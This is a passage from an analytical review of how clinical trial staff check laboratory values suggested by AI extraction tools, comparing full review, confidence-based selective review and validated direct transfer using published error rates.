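It is less certain that marking the source helps people catch errors. The best evidence comes from outside medicine. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers contained planted errors. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs from it, and a third had an AI-written explanation. Judgements took 46 seconds on average with the full article,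 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the explanation group accepted 87% of the answers when only 70% were right, and caught fewer of the wrong ones. The paragraph group accepted 65%, which was, if anything, slightly too sceptical. The explanation group's results are a fairly strong argument against putting an AI-written justification beside a laboratory value.

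*HoT* (2025) found a worse effect from highlighting. In the study, 63 students saw AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights on the key facts. Half of the answers were wrong. With highlights, the average time per answer fell from 62 seconds to 47, and the students recognised slightly more of the right answers. But they caught 55% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72% without.

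A difference in how the experiments selected text may explain much of this. Irons and colleagues used a separate search program to choose the paragraphs, whereas in *HoT* the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights. If a model's answer rests on a misreading of the question, the facts it highlights will tend to fit the same misreading. The rectangle on a laboratory report is usually like the highlights in *HoT*, because it marks what the extraction tool itself relied on. The tasks also differed, and the students had at most two minutes per question, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

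*HoT* estimates that highlights would improve people's overall accuracy in ordinary use, because most AI answers are right. Overall accuracy matters less here, because a coordinator who accepts a wrong value puts it in the trial record, whereas doubting a correct one only takes a few seconds to resolve. If the students' rates applied to a tool that got 10 values in 1,000 wrong, reviewers would miss about three of those errors without highlights and four or five with them. Reading a laboratory value is much simpler than checking a chain of arithmetic, so reviewers would probably miss fewer errors than this, but nothing suggests that highlights would help them catch more.

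People who work with clinical documents have the same worry. *EndoExtract* (2026) presents a tool that extracts data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. In its workshops, false reassurance was a primary concern about adopting the tool. Highlighting might encourage people to skim important fields and miss errors.

The rectangle cannot reveal some errors. If someone has uploaded another patient's report, it will mark the right row of the wrong document. For the potassium of 6.1, it marks a genuine result on a report that the laboratory had already replaced. The software also draws rectangles only for values it suggests. It made no suggestion for the platelet count, so nothing on the page drew attention to that row, and the highlighting on the other rows made it easier to overlook.

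Better design could solve part of this problem. A rectangle that includes the row label, the unit, any sign and the date above the column would show most of what the coordinator needs to compare, whereas a tight one around "12.6" leaves out the part that is wrong. Software could also shade rows that it recognised as results but did not match to a field. This would have exposed the platelet count if the tool had recognised the row but failed to match it. It would not help with a row the tool never recognised or a page that nobody scanned, so the coordinator still has to read the whole report.

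### What reviewers need on the screen

In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) studied people who extract data from patient records for research. Over eight months, they worked with nine researchers, most of them doctors, from seven cancer research teams to develop Libretto, a tool that extracts facts from clinical notes. The researchers tried it on fourteen tasks. The tasks were clinical extraction rather than trial data entry, and free-text notes are much messier than laboratory reports. The study is evidence of what reviewers want to see, but it didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how many errors they would catch.

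The researchers highly valued being able to click on an extracted fact and open the note it came from. One said this made the fact easy to verify. But they also wanted to know how far to trust the source. One would take a date of diagnosis only from the pathology specimen or the surgery, because doctors' notes are not always accurate. Another found two conflicting extractions from a single pathology report and knew which to use, because one came from the diagnostic section and the other from the clinical history. Notes can also contain old text that doctors copied from an earlier visit.

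A laboratory report can mislead in similar ways. Its previous-result column reprints old values beside the new ones, and a superseded report is less reliable than its replacement but looks exactly like it. If the screen described the potassium suggestion as "first report, 11:40", the coordinator would have a reason to look for a later report.

Sivaraman and colleagues recommend that future tools automatically flag conflicts for the reviewer. In the worked report, the software had both potassium results in the same file but displayed only one. It should have shown 6.1 and 4.2 together, with their times, and left the choice to the coordinator. This seems the study's most valuable suggestion, because it would make an error that only one check can catch hard to miss. The tool would need to limit what it shows, though. One early set of instructions in Libretto produced more than 300 extractions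 for a single patient, most of them redundant, and a hospital report that reprints months of earlier results could easily leave a coordinator with too many redundant results as well.

The researchers also wanted the tool to show its uncertainty, and some proposed confidence ratings or date ranges. Sivaraman and colleagues caution that such ratings tend to be unreliable. Coordinators can still use low scores to decide which values to check twice, but a high score doesn't justify checking a value less carefully.

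Libretto read long notes in separate pieces and sometimes returned a negative finding from a piece that had nothing to do with the question. A laboratory tool that reads one page at a time could make the same mistake and suggest "not done" for platelets because the first page doesn't mention them. A coordinator who accepts that suggestion would record the test as not done even though its result is on the last page. Software should therefore show "not found" when it finds no value, and leave it to the coordinator to enter "not done" after reading the whole report.

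## Reviewing only selected values, or validating an automatic transfer

Properly checking a report with twenty results takes 84 comparisons, and nearly all of them confirm that the tool was right. Supporters of selective review think this wastes the coordinator's attention, which should go to the values most likely to be wrong or most important to the trial.

If a tool gets 1 value in 100 wrong, four or five of the 450 blood chemistry results for one participant in the Beijing trial would be wrong. The coordinator would confirm about a hundred correct values for every wrong one, and few people stay alert through that. If software could pick out 45 values that contained four of the errors, about one check in eleven would involve an error, and the coordinator could spend ten times as long on each value in the same total time.

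Some errors also do more harm than others. In a trial of a drug that may damage the liver, a wrong bilirubin value matters far more than a wrong chloride value.

### What the good clinical practice guideline allows

The European Medicines Agency's good clinical practice guideline gives this view some support. Section 4.2.1 covers data manually transcribed from paper or an electronic health record. Both the need for verification and its extent "should take the criticality of the data into account". Since the need itself can vary, some transcribed data may presumably go unverified.

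The wording concerns how critical the data are, not how confident a tool is, so it is narrower than supporters of selective review might like. It supports skipping a value that matters little, but not skipping a critical value because the tool gave it a score of 98%. A sponsor that wants to do the latter has a better argument in the guideline's section on risk management, which asks sponsors to weigh how likely a problem is, how easily someone would detect it and how much damage it would do. A tested confidence score is reasonable evidence of likelihood. But monitors still have to verify that the more critical data agree with the source, so a high score alone seems a weak reason to exempt those data from checking at entry.

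A value that software reads and enters by itself also may not count as manually transcribed. If it doesn't, the sponsor has to rely on the guideline's rules for validating computer systems, and the investigator remains responsible for the accuracy of values that nobody at the site has seen.

### Choosing by type of field

*EndoExtract*, the tool for ultrasound reports on endometriosis, selects values for review by field type. Its designers first watched two research assistants copy findings from reports into spreadsheets. The assistants trusted numbers, such as the dimensions of the uterus, but doubted passages that called for clinical judgement. They also reported that long sessions reduced their concentration and raised the risk of errors.

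The designers built the interface around this difference in trust. Users must review five interpretive fields: the type of endometriosis, nodules on the right uterosacral ligament, nodules on the left uterosacral ligament, obliteration of the pouch of Douglas (the space behind the uterus), and deep disease of the bowel. The tool also extracts more than 150 quantitative fields automatically, which users can open and edit but don't have to. The designers left out confidence scores because users would have had to keep judging how uncertain the model was.

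Four experts, including a sonographer and a clinical research coordinator, discussed the result in a workshop. They found that the work now felt like checking and correcting rather than data entry, and highlighted evidence seemed to them to make item-by-item checking unnecessary. Numbers still took effort to verify because the reviewer had to relate each one to its context in the report. The participants preferred blank fields to unsupported values and asked that the software mark the blanks. The fear that reviewers would skim came up here too, and the tool does not yet have a feature to prevent it.

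*EndoExtract* provides evidence about which fields people trust, but its designers did not measure how often the tool got either kind of field wrong. A rule that exempts numbers from review would exempt nearly all laboratory results. In the worked report, it would have let through both the superseded potassium and the previous haemoglobin, since both were clean, plausible numbers. If numbers are hard to verify, people may also leave them unchecked to avoid the effort, so a lack of checking does not show that the numbers are safe.

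Selecting values by field makes more sense if the sponsor chooses the fields by their role in the trial. Coordinators could check every result that decides a dose or would reveal an expected side effect, whatever the tool's score. That rule is easy to explain to an inspector, and it still works if the scores turn out to be unreliable.

### Choosing by confidence score

A confidence score lets software select individual values for review instead of whole fields. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (Yu, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, CMR-EXTR, which extracts 52 values from free-text reports of heart scans. The team used 1,100 reports from one American hospital and kept a fifth for testing.

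CMR-EXTR gives each value a score, and a person reviews those that score below 0.7. The score is the average of three numbers, each between 0 and 1. The first measures plausibility by comparing the value with published reference values. It falls slowly as the value moves away from the reference average, to 0.95 at two standard deviations and 0.61 at six. The second measures stability. The tool extracts the value three times with a little randomness added, and the number is lower the more the three results differ. The third measures consistency, using 22 formulas that link values in the same report. For example, the ejection fraction should equal the stroke volume divided by the volume of the full left ventricle, times 100.

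CMR-EXTR extracted 99.65% of the values in the test reports correctly, but it got every value right in only 89.55% of the reports. This works out to 40 wrong values in 23 reports. Errors scattered at random would have affected about 37 reports, so the errors tended to occur in the same reports. In half of the errors, the tool took the value from another field, and in 15 it missed a value that was in the report.

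The accuracy figure comes from heart-scan reports, so it can't be assumed to hold for laboratory reports. The scoring method could work for them if it used relationships such as the one between haemoglobin and haematocrit, or the rule that direct bilirubin can't be higher than total bilirubin.

Yu and colleagues checked 100 values that scored below 0.7 and found 42% wrong, compared with 1% of 100 values that scored above 0.7. However, the scores can miss a repeated error. The tool sets plausibility at 0.7 if a value has no reference distribution, and consistency at 0.7 if no formula uses the value. If both apply and the tool makes the same mistake three times, stability is 1 and the average is 0.8, so the error passes however large it is.

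### How many errors each method leaves

To compare the two methods, let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers detect when they check every value. Full review then leaves *e*(1 − *d*) of all values wrong.

Under selective review, let *s* be the share of errors that fall among the selected values, and *d′* the share of those errors that reviewers detect. Reviewers catch *s*·*d′* of all errors, so *e*(1 − *s*·*d′*) of all values remain wrong. Both formulas assume that reviewers correct every error they notice and never change a correct value to a wrong one.

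A tool that gets 3% of 10,000 values wrong makes 300 errors. All the rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how the formulas behave.

| Method | Assumed rates | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | *d* = 0.70 | 210 | 90 |
| Selective review, better filter | *s* = 0.80, *d′* = 0.90 | 216 | 84 |
| Selective review, weaker filter | *s* = 0.70, *d′* = 0.90 | 189 | 111 |

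Selective review leaves fewer errors than full review only when *s*·*d′* is greater than *d*, where *s* is the share of errors the filter captures, and *d′* and *d* are the detection rates under selective and full review. With these detection rates, the filter has to capture more than 78% of the errors (0.70 divided by 0.90). The tool's error rate affects the size of the difference between the two methods, but not which one leaves fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.3% instead of 3%, full review would leave 9 errors and selective review 8 or 11, so the choice would hardly matter.

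Selective review can leave fewer errors than full review only if reviewers detect a larger share of errors when they have less to check. If they detected 70% of errors either way, selective review would leave more errors, because no filter captures all of them, and its only benefit would be the time it saves.

The time saved may still justify the extra errors. If the filter selects 1,000 of the 10,000 values, the weaker version leaves 21 more errors than full review but requires only a tenth of the checking. A sponsor could reasonably accept this for values that play little part in the analysis. The formulas give a wrong chloride and a wrong bilirubin equal weight, so it would be sensible to do the calculation separately for the critical fields, where 21 extra errors could matter a great deal.

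### Errors with high confidence scores

With the better filter, 60 of the 84 remaining errors are in values that nobody reviewed. Training reviewers to catch every error they see would remove only the other 24. The weaker filter leaves 90 errors in unreviewed values, as many as full review leaves in total, so even with perfect reviewers, selective review could only match that total. The success of selective review therefore depends on how many errors the tool makes with high confidence.

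*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) explains why such errors are common. A language model's confidence mostly reflects how probable its output characters are, given the text it received. If poor text recognition turns a smudged 1.4 into 1.1, the model copies 1.1 with high confidence because nothing in its input suggests another digit.

Kumar, who works for a software company, tested three common kinds of score on business invoices, where the model had failed on 26% of the fields. The scores were the probability the model assigned to its output, the model's rating of that output from 0 to 100, and the agreement among five repeated extractions. A right value scored higher than a wrong one only 69% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kumar's own method reached 93%. It has the model read the page in two differently structured ways, checks whether the results agree, and adds signals such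 as the sharpness of the image. The test covered only 267 fields, and invoices vary more than laboratory reports, but the result suggests that a useful score has to draw on the condition of the page as well as the model's assessment of its own output.

Even a very good score would miss some errors in laboratory data. The tool read the superseded potassium of 6.1 correctly, so the score could well have been high. If a tool takes a whole set of results from the previous-result column, the haemoglobin will still be consistent with the haematocrit, because both come from the same earlier sample.

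Selective review also misses omitted results if the software scores only the values it suggests. CMR-EXTR does score empty fields, but it gives them the maximum stability score when all three attempts find nothing. A selective system should therefore send every required field without a suggestion to a person.

The cut-off can also let through more errors than intended. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) used shop receipts to test a common way of setting it. The software finds the lowest score that keeps the error rate among accepted values in a sample at or below 10%, then accepts everything above that score. On other receipts, the error rate among accepted values averaged 10.5% and exceeded the limit in half of the repetitions. When Gurram used the same receipts to develop a more complex score and set its cut-off, the error rate averaged 12.7%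 and exceeded the limit in 95% of repetitions.

Gurram, who also works for an AI company, chose a deliberately hard test in which only 49% of the extracted values were correct. A laboratory tool should be correct much more often, but any tool can use the same remedy of building the score on one set of reports, setting the cut-off on a second, and measuring the error rate on a third. Using separate sets for the score and the cut-off brought the average error rate down to 9.6%, although nearly half of the repetitions were still above 10%. A sponsor that wants a firm limit on the error rate rather than an average has to accept far fewer values without review. Under the strictest of Gurram's guarantees, the software could accept only 6% of values.

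### Checking a random sample of the rest

A site that reviews only selected values can't calculate *s* from that review alone, because nobody has counted the errors in the other values. It can estimate their number by checking a random sample of the unreviewed values.

Suppose the filter selects 1,000 of 10,000 values and reviewers find 216 errors. If reviewers detect 90% of the errors in the values they review, the selected values contained about 240 errors. Someone then checks 600 of the other 9,000 values and finds 4 wrong. At that rate, about 60 of the 9,000 are wrong, which brings the total to about 300 errors. The share of all errors that the filter selected, *s*, is therefore about 240/300, or 0.80.

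This appears slightly better than full review, but the estimate rests on only four errors. Allowing for chance, *s* could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.93. Even checking 3,000 values and finding 20 errors would leave a range of roughly 0.73 to 0.85, which includes the break-even point of 0.78. Data from a single trial usually wouldn't be enough to show whether it is better than full review. A vendor that pools results from many trials has a better chance of finding out.

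The estimate is even less certain when errors cluster within documents. Gurram found such clustering, and it made a sample only about as informative as an independent sample half its size. A sponsor who checks 600 values from 30 reports may therefore learn little more than from 300 unrelated values. Checking a few values from each of many randomly chosen reports is better than checking every value in a few reports.

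The person who checks the sample must also be more reliable than an ordinary reviewer. Someone who sees the suggestions and misses 30% of the errors will undercount them, making the filter look better than it is. Independent entry works well here because the extra typing is manageable for a sample.

The same arithmetic changes the interpretation of CMR-EXTR's results. Yu and colleagues reviewed fewer than 1% of the values when preparing their training data. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 values score below 0.7 and that 42 of those 100 are wrong. If 1% of the other 9,900 are also wrong, there are 99 more errors, and the filter has caught only 30% of the total. But the 1% error rate comes from one error in a sample of 100, which is also compatible with a true rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the filter has caught 68%. Despite the large difference between the 42% and 1% error rates, the filter could therefore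 be catching most of the errors or less than a third.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a study in which reviewers checked information extracted from trial protocols. They confirmed 35 of the 40 lowest-confidence extractions and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. Checking both groups is the right design, but the random sample is too small. Even if one in ten of the higher-confidence extractions were wrong, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

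Under the European guideline, monitors may need to adjust their sample sizes based on earlier results. A sponsor could sensibly apply the same approach to selective review by starting with full review, introducing the filter once it has a decent estimate of *s*, and continuing to check a random sample afterwards. The sample would be larger after any change to the tool or the report layouts.

### Sending laboratory data directly

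Where a hospital can send laboratory results directly from its own systems, there is a good case for validating the transfer instead of checking each value. For data that move between computer systems, the guideline requires validated interfaces, along with validated processes or other suitable ones such as reconciliation. It does not require a person to compare every value.

To validate a connection, the site and sponsor would send known results through it for each laboratory test, including difficult cases such as "<5" or a corrected value, and compare what arrives with what they sent. During the trial, they would check samples of the transferred data against the laboratory's records, and they would repeat the validation whenever the laboratory changed a unit or a test code.

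*Evaluating the Impact of Electronic Health Record to Electronic Data Capture Technology* (Patruno, Panzarella and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with typing. Five data managers at Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) each spent an hour entering laboratory results and vital signs by hand and, a week later, an hour using transfer software called Archer. They entered 3,023 values with 100 errors by hand, and 4,768 values with 1 error using Archer. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. But everyone used Archer second, after practice with a predetermined set of patients and visits, and MSK's innovation hub had collaborated on the technology.

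Ammour, Griffon and colleagues (2023), in *TransFAIR study*, ran a harder test with six trials at three European hospitals. They built a copy of each trial's database. Staff typed data into the real database as usual and used the transfer software to fill the copy, reviewing the prefilled values before sending them. The main analysis left out the Paris trial because most of its data were on paper.

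In the other five trials, 4,118 laboratory values matched the manual entries, 185 differed, and 4,373 were missing from the transfer. Where both databases had a value, they agreed 96% of the time. Some of the mismatches could be errors in the manual entries, so the remaining 4% isn't the transfer's error rate. Most of the missing values were in fields that record whether someone took the sample or did the test. Software could fill in these fields whenever a result exists. The transfer also supplied 1,457 laboratory values that the trials' own databases lacked.

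Other studies had similar results. In Beijing, Yuan and colleagues found that all 7,767 of the transferred blood chemistry values they checked were correct, but those values came from six patients at one hospital, and the study tested the same few mappings thousands of times. In the London pilot, Archer mapped and transferred all the laboratory data, according to Applied Clinical Trials, but this does not show that the values were correct. *Comparing the Accuracy of Traditional vs. FHIR®-Based Extraction* (Garza, Spencer and colleagues, 2024) reports that data from electronic records were significantly more accurate than traditionally collected data in two trials, and *Comparing the Accuracy of Traditional vs. Electronic Health Record Extracted Data* (2025) reports the same for another comparison.

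Automatic transfer isn't always accurate, though. *Real-time data in cancer registries* (Berkx, Kurk and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of more than 95% for laboratory data extracted automatically for a Dutch cancer registry, which could still mean several errors in every hundred values. A registry's data differ from a trial's, but the figure is a useful comparison for small pilots that report 100% accuracy.

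Many sites can't use a direct connection, or don't use the one they have. *Automated Electronic Health Record to Electronic Data Capture Transfer in Clinical Studies* (Mueller, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) describes German medical practices with many different record systems, most of which can't exchange data. According to MSK, each new study also needs set-up work for its own database, though later studies need less. In the American community oncology study described in *Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection*, 91% of 43,941 data points were eligible for transfer, but staff entered 33% by hand, including more than 10,000 eligible values.

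### Scanned reports and wrong mappings

Good results for direct transfer don't show that people can stop checking AI suggestions, because an extraction tool still has to work out what each number on a page represents. Most of the evidence also excludes paper reports. Ammour and colleagues left out the paper-based trial, and the Beijing accuracy figure covers only values that arrived electronically. Scanned reports still need one of the human checks, even at a site where a validated connection transfers everything else.

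An automatic transfer can also copy every number correctly but put it in the wrong field. If someone maps the hospital's code for direct bilirubin to the form's field for total bilirubin, every participant at that site will have a recorded total bilirubin that is too low. Because these errors all go in the same direction, they don't partly cancel out as a coordinator's occasional misreadings do, and they could make a harmful drug look safe. Comparing the number sent with the number received won't reveal the mistake, because the two are identical.

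A reviewer who compares the full test name, specimen and unit on a few original reports from each laboratory with those on the form should see such an error on the first report. The sponsor's statisticians might also notice that one site's bilirubin values are far lower than other sites'. The reviewer has to repeat the check against original reports after changes, since a laboratory can rename a test or switch units long after the sponsor has validated the connection.

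Validation of an automatic transfer needs a separate test for corrected results. In the community oncology study, the connection could resend a value when the source changed. A connection that sent each result only once would have delivered the potassium of 6.1 at 11:40 and never replaced it with 4.2.

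## How accurate staff and extraction tools have been

Human review is most useful if people read values more accurately than the tool, or at least make errors on different values. Few studies have tested this on laboratory reports in a trial. Most of the available error rates come from intensive care, audits of trial databases, or the extraction of findings from narrative reports, and they range from well under 1% of values to about a third. Much of that variation comes from differences in what people had to read and how researchers defined an error.

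### Copying a number by hand

Sowan, Vera and colleagues (2019), in *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, studied a task similar to a coordinator's. In an American intensive care unit, a technician measured each patient's blood glucose with a handheld meter and wrote the result in a paper log. A nurse then typed it into a flow sheet in the electronic record, working from the meter, the log or the technician's spoken report. The meter also stored the reading and later uploaded it, so the researchers could compare the log and the flow sheet with a reliable original.

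The log had 98 errors in 4,441 entries (2.2%), and the flow sheet had 242 in 2,985 (8.1%). Most were small. The middle half of the flow-sheet errors were between 3 mg/dL too low and 4 mg/dL too high, too small for any range check to detect. The largest was 110 mg/dL too low. The errors led to 30 wrong insulin doses.

Staff left out far more values than they miscopied. Of 5,049 tests, 608 never reached the log and 2,064 never reached the flow sheet. Omissions on this scale are unlikely in a trial, because an EDC system would flag an empty required field. These were care records, and a nurse looking after critically ill patients works under more pressure than a coordinator with a printed report, so the 8% is more a warning about hurried copying than an estimate for trials. The researchers also paired each copy with a test done within the hour, so they may have paired some copies with the wrong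 test when a patient had several close together.

In the study, 2,616 tests had an entry in both places, and both entries were wrong in 43 of them. If the mistakes had been unrelated, these error rates would have produced about five such cases. A nurse who took the value from the log copied the technician's error, and a coordinator who copies a tool's suggestion also copies any error in it.

Most other counts of errors in hand copying are around 3%. In *Automated image transcription for perinatal blood pressure monitoring using mobile health technology*, participants in the US state of Georgia photographed their blood pressure monitors and typed in the readings, and about 3% of the typed values were wrong. The participants were not trained staff, but they only had to copy a number from a display in front of them. *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method*, from a fertility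 laboratory, cites error rates of 0.83% to 5% for transcription in clinical laboratories, depending on whether the entry is a number or text. The data managers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who got 3.3% of values wrong when typing, are the closest match because they were entering laboratory results and vital signs for trials. It seems reasonable to guess that a coordinator typing laboratory values once would get 2 to 4% of them wrong. That is several times the rate implied for the West African clerks, who typed from the study's own forms.

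### Audits that start from the form and audits that start from the source

Error rates depend heavily on which document people copy from. Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008), in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, averaged the error rates in published audits. The average was 14 errors per 10,000 fields when audits compared the paper case report form with the database, and 976, about seventy times as many, when they compared the original source with the database.

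In a form-to-database audit, auditors treat the form as correct. If a coordinator reads the direct bilirubin row by mistake and writes 0.4 in the box for total bilirubin, and a clerk then types 0.4, the form and the database agree and the auditors find no error. The figure of 14 therefore measures typing and processing errors that remained in the database. A source-to-database audit compares the database with the medical record, so it also counts values taken from the wrong row, page or date. The 976 came from 42 articles, mainly on registries, so the two averages probably differ in the kind of research as well as in the method.

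Nahm and colleagues' own audits help explain the gap. At 24 sites in four addiction trials, they compared the source with the database and still found only 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields. Staff at these sites had recorded visits on structured worksheets, which served as the source, and then typed the data into a system with extensive on-screen checks. In an epilepsy trial where staff abstracted data directly from more complex hospital records, the audit found 139 errors in 3,250 fields, or 428 per 10,000, although the fields came from only five participants. Most errors seem to come from finding and interpreting the value rather than typing it.

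A laboratory report falls somewhere between the worksheet and the hospital record, because its results have labels and units but the coordinator still has to choose the right report, row and column. An extraction tool does this search, so it could prevent more errors than a tool that only saved typing, but it can also choose the wrong report, row or column.

### The cost of finding errors later

If an error gets past confirmation, a monitor may still find it, but this can take a lot of work. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes an academic trial of the drug cediranib in ovarian cancer, which used single data entry and had relatively little on-site monitoring. After the drug appeared to work, its manufacturer wanted to use the trial in an application to sell the drug. Monitors from a contractor then compared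 the forms with patients' notes. They spent 594 visit days at 63 sites and raised 3,253 queries, or 6.7 per participant.

A query isn't necessarily an error, and the contractor didn't give the trial team a summary of what changed, so the error rate against the source is unknown. The rates Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues report (0.47% of 7,686 key data points and 0.18% of 59,261 supporting ones) come from a separate comparison of the forms with the database. They can be compared with the 14 per 10,000 in the 2008 review, but they don't measure the errors found by source data verification.

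The two checks together hardly affected the main result. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast the cancer progressed or patients died in two treatment groups, stayed at 0.57. Recorded side effects rose slightly, and recorded high blood pressure rose more, but the changes did not consistently favour one group. Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues conclude that the effort is hard to justify.

Supporters of selective review can fairly cite this, because scattered errors are unlikely to overturn a clear trial result. But that result depended on when the cancer progressed or patients died, and a few wrong dates can make little difference to an average over hundreds of people. A wrong platelet count used to decide whether one participant gets a dose has an immediate effect. The 594 visit days also support careful confirmation, since a coordinator who already has the report open can correct a value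 in seconds.

### An experiment with prefilled forms

*Improving the Efficacy of the Data Entry Process for Clinical Research* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the most useful experiment on people working with a tool. The researchers recruited 24 people with medical degrees, clinical research experience or clinical jobs, and randomly assigned 12 to fill in mock eCRFs by hand and 12 to check mock eCRFs that software had already filled in. The source documents were admission records and imaging reports for 120 children at a Shanghai hospital, half with congenital heart disease and half with pneumonia. Users could click a button to go from a prefilled answer to the text it came from.

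To create the reference answers, two researchers independently filled in every form without the software, and a third settled their disagreements. This is much better than letting the person who checks the tool also decide whether it was right.

| | By hand | Software alone | Person checking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all fields | 90.4% | 92.8% | 97.2% |
| Heart disease, typed values only | 96.3% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
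| Pneumonia, all fields | 84.2% | 84.2% | 92.2% |

The figures for people are the median accuracy in each group. Having people check prefilled forms also cut the median time per form by about a third, from 104 to 70 seconds for heart disease and from 73 to 49 seconds for pneumonia. Overall, people with the software did better than either people or software alone, which is good evidence that people and software don't make all the same mistakes.

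The row for typed values is the closest to laboratory data, because these fields asked for measurements such as the size of a hole in the heart. People working by hand were more accurate than the software on these fields. When they checked the software's answers instead, their accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance, but they took about a third less time. For numbers, the experiment is much stronger evidence that checking the software's answers saves time than that it improves accuracy.

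Han and colleagues also sorted the assisted group's 1,727 errors. Participants had left 1,228 wrong prefilled answers unchanged and had changed 499 answers incorrectly. In the typed fields, 105 of 121 errors (87%) were unchanged answers. These are shares of the errors that remained, so they don't directly show how often people missed a mistake, but they allow a rough estimate. In the typed fields, the software was wrong 5.8% of the time and the assisted group about 3%. If 87% of that 3% came from unchanged answers, participants let through about 45% of the software's wrong values. The same calculation over all field types gives roughly 30%, which happens to match the 70% detection rate assumed in the earlier comparison of full and selective review.

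Both estimates are inexact because they treat a median as an average, but the higher figure for typed values is plausible. A wrong "yes" may contradict something the reader remembers from the admission record, while 0.6 centimetres looks no more unusual than 0.8.

The software was an older kind that recognised medical terms and matched them to standard vocabularies, and Han and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to real trials. Although they had built a prefilling tool, they also suggest that such software could act as an independent second reader. Its entries would go to the monitor and never be shown to the person entering data, which is close to independent entry.

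### Two routes to 100%

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the clinical application effect of eSource record tools*, compared typing with software extraction in an observational study of a cosmetic chin treatment in southern China. For 62 patients, coordinators typed data from the outpatient record into a 33-field form. Software, again of an earlier generation, filled in the same form, and the coordinators checked its entries. The form included vital signs but no laboratory results.

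On first entry, the coordinators got 1,919 of the 2,046 fields right (93.79%) and the software got 1,983 right (96.92%). Filling in and checking the form took 277 seconds per patient by hand and 55 with the software. The coordinators mainly made errors in numbers with decimal places, while the software tended to get dates, times and the patient's history of cosmetic treatment wrong. The software's score somewhat overstates its reading ability, because some of the fields came straight from structured data.

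Wang and colleagues report that both sets of data were 100% accurate after a monitor checked the typed data and the coordinator checked the extracted data. The article does not describe testing the final values against an independent reference. As with the 0% error rate in the West African study, the figure means that every error found had been corrected.

If the coordinators overlooked any of the software's mistakes, both the 96.92% and the 100% count those mistakes as correct. The coordinators found 63. If that was only half of them, the software made 126 errors, almost the same as the 127 that the monitor found in the coordinators' typing, and its apparent advantage disappears. The monitor may have missed some errors too, so either method could have been more accurate.

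Errors shared by both methods could have gone undetected. A coordinator who misread an unclear decimal when typing would probably misread it again when checking the software's value. Wang and colleagues also found wrong numbers and dates in the doctors' original records, which neither method can correct by comparing a form with its source.

The team could have tested the 100% figure with little extra work, because it had two versions of the same 2,046 fields. Comparing them before anyone made corrections would have shown every field on which the coordinator and the software disagreed. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about four fields.

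*Who labels best?*, a study of data extraction from reports on blood clots in the lung, includes a better test. After software had extracted the data and people had resolved the doubtful fields, the researchers checked a random 400 of the fields they had initially accepted and confirmed no hidden errors. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%, and the researchers acknowledge that a very small error rate could remain.

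### Current language models against people

Large language models now do most of this kind of extraction in research, and their accuracy compared with people's varies a great deal. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) compared models with a human annotator on 51 features in 111 breast pathology reports. GPT-4o got 96.1% right and the annotator 95.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A smaller model that a hospital could run more easily on its own computers got 91.6%, clearly less than the annotator.

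In a conference abstract, Bitterman (2025) reports that trial coordinators were 66% accurate at collecting adverse events from medical notes and an AI system was 98% accurate. The abstract lists the two figures in a confusing order, but the 98% must be the system's because the abstract describes it as more accurate. Coordinators who used the system needed over 40% less time. The developers tested their own system, and an abstract leaves little room to explain how they defined a correct answer. Deciding whether a note describes an adverse event is also much harder than reading a potassium result.

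*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with three models at extracting data from 49 endometriosis ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic, using a form with 185 fields. An expert prepared and double-checked the reference answers. The assistant got 98.4% right. The best model, which had 20 billion parameters and ran on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card, got 86.0%, and the two smaller ones got 80.5% and 78.9%. The researchers kept the models local to protect patient privacy, and larger ones might well have done better.

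The best model's accuracy depended strongly on the type of field.

| Type of field | Number of fields | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Number | 6 | 92.7% |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Category | 157 | 77.3% |

In text and categorical fields, the model left out findings or mapped terms inconsistently. The assistant rarely misinterpreted a finding, but it made mistakes in applying the form's rules. For example, it read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but did not split it across three fields. Li and colleagues conclude that people and models make complementary errors, so software could check dates and numbers against set rules while people review the rest.

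The figures don't establish that conclusion. The study doesn't report human accuracy by field type or any tests of significance. The assistant made roughly 145 errors in all, and the model made about 24 on the dates and numbers. The model was more accurate on those fields if 25 of the assistant's errors were there, but less accurate if only ten were. The description of the assistant's mistakes makes the first possibility plausible. The field-type figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall figure, because weighting them by the number of fields gives about 78% instead of 86%.

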